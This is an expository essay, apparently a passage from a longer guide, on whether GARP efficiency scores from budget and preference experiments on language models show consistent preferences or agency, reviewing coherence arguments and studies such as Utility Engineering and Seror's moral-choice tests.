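| Preference reading, if the ranking belongs to the model in every role | All four versions favour the same good to a similar degree |
| Preference reading, if the ranking belongs to the assistant character | The answers with no role match the assistant's, and the human role gives different ones |
| Textbook reading | All four versions give the same allocations, whatever the goods are |
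| Simulation reading | The answers with no role match those in the human role, and both resemble people's choices more than the assistant's do |

The efficiency score alone would not be enough, because the model could score 1 in every role while choosing differently in each. Researchers should also score the choices from different roles together. Two response rules that each score 1 can violate GARP when mixed, as equal points and equal quantities do, so a high combined score would suggest that the model used the same ranking or rule in every role.

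If the role makes no difference, the preference and textbook readings are both still possible. Replacing the meat and tomatoes with other goods, such as payments on different dates, at the same exchange rates would help to separate them, since a preference between foods should not carry over unchanged. The researchers would also need a role that ought to change the answers, such as a person who hates meat, to check that the role can affect the model's answers at all. They should also report refusals as results, because if the assistant often declines to choose for itself but readily chooses as a human, the human role is producing answers that the assistant would not give.

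A role can also change a model's assumptions about the situation. In a hiring experiment by Horton and colleagues, a minimum wage raised the average hourly pay of the workers the models hired by $1.31 when the prompt gave no typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. They suggest that without this figure the models may have guessed a typical wage from the wages applicants requested. Similarly, a model might assume that the Harris family has children to feed and that a lone decision maker doesn't. A second version of the test could therefore state the same facts in every role, such as how many people will eat the food and what is already in the fridge. If the differences between roles then disappeared, the roles had probably been changing the model's assumptions about the situation and not its ranking of the foods.

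## Efficiency scores as evidence of agency

A high efficiency score indicates that a language model's 25 answers are consistent, so a utility function fits them. Inferring from this that the model is an agent goes far beyond those answers, because agency here means having goals that guide behaviour across situations.

### From consistent choices to goals

An efficiency score of 0.998 is weaker evidence of agency than it appears, because each score applies only to one wording and one role. GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues stated the prices differently.

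Afriat proved that consistent choices can be represented by a utility function. Andrews adds that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies about the recorded choices, so no other rationality test on the same choices could reject a model that passes. This guarantee covers only the recorded choices, because two utility functions that fit all 25 budgets can imply different choices on the next one.

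No theorem shows that a system has goals if its choices fit a utility function, and the half-and-half program's choices fit one even though it has no goals. Whether an efficiency score is evidence of agency therefore depends on why the model answered as it did.

If the allocations express the model's own preference, they are evidence of agency only to the extent that the same ranking guides what the model does in other tasks. A ranking that appears only when someone asks the model to divide points is too narrow to count as a goal.

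On the textbook reading, the efficiency score measures skill or the effects of training. An agent could use this skill to pursue its goals more effectively, but the skill doesn't require agency, since a spreadsheet can also solve budget problems.

On the simulation reading, the efficiency score describes the person the model is portraying. The score can still matter for behaviour, because if a developer gives a model tools and a persona and leaves it running for a week, the persona's goals may guide real actions for as long as the portrayal lasts.

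### A worked example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a perfect record should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a researcher gives equal prior probability to random choice and each of the three readings, then sees a record with no GARP violations. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of a violation-free record | Posterior |
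|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Preference reading | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Textbook reading | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Simulation reading | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.250 |

Each posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products, which is about 0.6. The probability of the preference reading rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Two-thirds of that increase comes from ruling out random choice, and the rest from the assumption that a simulated person makes more mistakes. The preference reading does not become more probable relative to the textbook reading, because the record was equally likely under both.

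Adding more budgets barely raises the posterior for the preference reading. Even if random choice had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the record, the posterior would rise only from 0.3748 to 0.3750.

The score would be informative if the rival explanations predicted failure. Suppose researchers hid the budget problems in ordinary shopping errands, varied the persona and scored all the choices together. Suppose also that the probability of a violation-free record were 0.7 for a model with real preferences, 0.1 for one following a response rule, 0.1 for one portraying a person and 0.001 for one choosing at random. A violation-free record would then raise the probability that the model has real preferences from 0.25 to 0.78. Passing this harder test would be stronger evidence, even though a model with real preferences would pass it less often. Researchers could estimate these likelihoods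 by training some models to follow a response rule, prompting others to portray a person, and counting how often each kind passes.

Even a real preference would not establish agency, because the model might not act on it as a goal in other settings. If half of the models with a real ranking of foods did so, the probability that the model had such a goal would be only about 0.19, half the posterior of 0.375 in the table.

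### Coherence and goal-directedness

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have long debated whether coherent choices imply goals. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that agents whose decisions fit no utility function defeat themselves. Suppose a man prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He ends up with his original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

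The same can happen with budgets. In the earlier example with a score of 0.8, the chooser had a budget of 10 at prices (1, 2) and another budget of 10 at prices (2, 1), and bought 6 units of each good in total. It could have bought 8 of each by choosing (6, 2) from the first budget and (2, 6) from the second. An improvement like this is possible whenever each of two chosen bundles is strictly revealed preferred to the other, because swapping the bundles between the budgets leaves money to spare.

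Rohin Shah argued in a 2018 essay that maximising some utility function doesn't imply having goals, because any behaviour maximises one. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. More generally, following any rule that picks an action after each history h maximises the function U(h, a) that is 1 if a is the action the rule picks and 0 otherwise. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that this argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

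One way to restore the connection is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Shah's construction lets it depend on the agent's whole history, including its actions. If it can depend only on pizza and pennies, no function that values pennies can explain why the man paid to get his own slice back.

Budget experiments already have a restriction of this kind, because Afriat's utility function ranks only bundles, so random choosers can fail the test. Without the restriction, researchers could count the same bundle as a different outcome in every question, and any 25 answers would fit some function. A high score therefore isn't trivial, despite Shah's argument, though the argument still applies in a weaker form to choosers like the half-and-half program.

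The restriction also has to match what the chooser cares about. At the two sets of prices above, the half-and-half program buys a total of 7.5 units of each good, while always spending everything on the cheaper good would buy 10 of each. If only the totals matter, the program has lost a quarter of what it could have had, despite its perfect score. It may have lost nothing if someone eats each bundle on the day it arrives and likes variety. Calling a choice self-defeating therefore requires knowing what the chooser wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their choices might thwart.

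Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if coherence doesn't logically require goals. This is plausible for an agent that cares about something and notices that its choices work against it. But a model dividing imaginary points loses nothing by contradicting itself, so any pressure has to come from its developers. Training it for consistency may change its answers without making it more goal-directed.

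In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or waste resources. The theorems usually cited for this claim, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, state that preferences which satisfy certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that anyone who violates an axiom will pursue a dominated strategy.

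Thornley's main example concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent must rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no ranking between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off. It can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, and its preferences can remain incomplete.

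Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that his argument was about dominated strategies and never relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The responses collected on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page include a coherence theorem that John Wentworth and David Lorell offered for a deliberately simple setting. Thornley's solution requires the agent to remember what it turned down. A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation can't do this, so it could still suffer the loss if the outcomes were real.

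### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded from the consistency of models' choices that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". The choices they studied were far more varied than those in a budget task.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and required an answer of "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and presented the outcomes in both orders.

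To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher mean about 84 per cent of the time.

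A single utility function better predicted the choices of models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. The largest models' choices formed cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. These models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the prizes than smaller models did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

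This last result comes closest to testing whether the rankings guide behaviour, but naming a painting is a statement rather than an action. When Zhou and Ackerman offered models prizes that the models had ranked highly, the models' work didn't improve.

Stability across wordings is better evidence that the choices reflect preferences. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's rankings of the options changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, rephrased them, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software engineering tasks.

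But the same method produces rankings when a model plays someone else. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various US politicians and fitted utilities to the answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. These rankings clearly describe portrayals, so fitting a utility function doesn't establish whose values it represents.

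The models' utilities also became more similar as capability increased, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pretraining data. The models could have acquired the same values, or they could have learned, from the same text, which outcomes people generally consider better.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that the utility functions predict other choices better when answers are averaged over both orders, which turns these responses into a 50-50 split. But averaging would remove a position bias whatever its cause, so the better predictions don't rule out a bias that sometimes hides a real preference.

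### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such rankings extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For an outcome about saving a species, the versions might describe increasingly secure recoveries.

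They kept 100 of these series and tested 16 model configurations. Each configuration compared every version in a series with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A series passed against a particular outcome if the model chose better versions at least as often as worse ones.

On average, only 59.5 per cent passed. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could evidently identify the better version but didn't apply that ordering consistently when comparing the two versions with other outcomes.

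Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1 per cent for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3 per cent for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

The test is strict about dips, since a single small one is enough to fail a series, but a model can pass even if its choices don't depend on the version at all. A model that always answered "A" would choose every version half the time and pass every series. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but on average it chose the best versions only slightly more often than the worst. It had also written the versions, which may have given it an advantage.

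These results weaken the claim that coherent values emerge with scale, which Andrews describes as contested, but the pass rates don't cleanly measure how coherent each model is. Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often predict a model's choices better than one does, which is a separate reason to doubt the claim.

### Revealed preference applied to moral questions

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) used GARP to test 39 models on moral questions. The models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that withholding the truth is acceptable to prevent emotional harm, and another was that restricting people's autonomy is acceptable if this improves overall welfare.

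To create trade-offs, Seror gave the answers prices. For instance, each point of agreement might cost 2 for the first statement and 1 for the others, with a budget of 12. A model could then answer 2 to everything, or raise the first answer to 3 and lower two of the others to 1. In other rounds, some or all of the scales ran from 5 down to 0. In each of 160 rounds, every model chose from 100 randomly selected sets of answers that fit the budget.

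The efficiency scores ranged from 0.167 to 0.417, far below those in budget tasks, partly because the list often left out a model's favourite answers. The test treats a model as having rejected every set of answers within the budget, including sets it never saw, so even a model with fixed moral views could seem to contradict itself.

Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked randomly from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 per cent of them. About two would do so by luck, so some models probably did answer systematically, though it is hard to tell which. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but not GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't fit the idea that coherence increases with scale.

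Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0.267 and 0.294, no better than typical random choosers. A model of the same name had scored close to 1 in budget tasks, so a high score in one domain evidently doesn't guarantee systematic choices in another.

Because the lists were random, Seror's design can detect some response rules that a budget task might miss. Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which had the same effect as choosing at random. But a model could get a relatively high score by always picking the most moderate answers, since this maximises a utility function that peaks in the middle of the scale. Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal answers were all between 2.2 and 3.1. Random answers would probably also produce estimates near the middle, so these figures are weak evidence of moral views.

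Some models generated comments on their choices. Mistral Medium's comment on one answer was that it was a random selection because the model had no personal preferences. Its comment on another was that it assumed the user shared its "moral values and preferences". Seror notes that the test can't distinguish principled reasoning from imitation of moral discussion in the training text, and doesn't claim that the models understand morality.

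### What a low score means

A low score is also weak evidence against agency. People clearly have goals, yet more than half of those in the GPT-3.5 experiment violated GARP when choosing food.

In the invented probabilities from earlier, a model with real preferences had a 0.1 chance of at least one violation. A record with a violation would then lower the probability of the preference reading from 0.25 to about 0.06. But if such a model made mistakes as often as people do with food, its chance of a violation would be closer to 0.5, and the same record would leave the probability at 0.25.

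A model with goals may also score low because of arithmetic errors, an unfamiliar format or a mixture of roles.

Incomplete preferences are another possible cause. A chooser might always want more food but have no view about how much meat is worth a tomato. It would not prefer any bundle that uses the whole budget over another that does. It could therefore pick one of these bundles at random, score about 0.72, and never act against its preferences. Its goal of getting more food could still guide its other behavior, such as looking for discounts or refusing to leave money unspent.

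A low efficiency score is stronger evidence if it stays low after researchers give the model a calculator, fix its role and try several wordings. Even then, it is evidence only against a stable ranking of the goods in the test. A model might divide meat and tomatoes at random and still work persistently to finish a programming task.

### Trusting a model with a budget

A high efficiency score is more useful for deciding whether to let a model spend money on someone's behalf than as evidence of agency. A family that wants help with the shopping needs sensible purchases, whether the model is acting on a preference, applying a textbook method or portraying a careful shopper.

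Consistency makes the purchases partly predictable. Suppose an assistant buys 5 units each of A and B when both cost 1 and the budget is 10. The price of B then doubles and the budget rises to 16. The old bundle would now cost 15, so the assistant can still afford it. If it bought 4 units of A or fewer, its new bundle would have cost 10 or less at the old prices, and the two choices would violate GARP. A consistent assistant must therefore buy more than 4 units of A.

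Andrews cites a 2025 forecasting study by Paleka and colleagues, who asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events. Models that gave more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Whether the same holds for spending is an open question, since a shopping assistant can be perfectly consistent and still buy the wrong things. The family would also need a high score on requests worded the way its members write them.

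To check whether the assistant is following the family's tastes, a researcher could score its purchases together with purchases the family made itself. If the family had bought the 5 units of each good, and the assistant then spent the budget of 16 on 2 units of A and 7 of B, the combined record would violate GARP. Either the family's tastes have changed or the assistant is following someone else's. In both cases, the assistant's purchases could still score 1 when scored alone.
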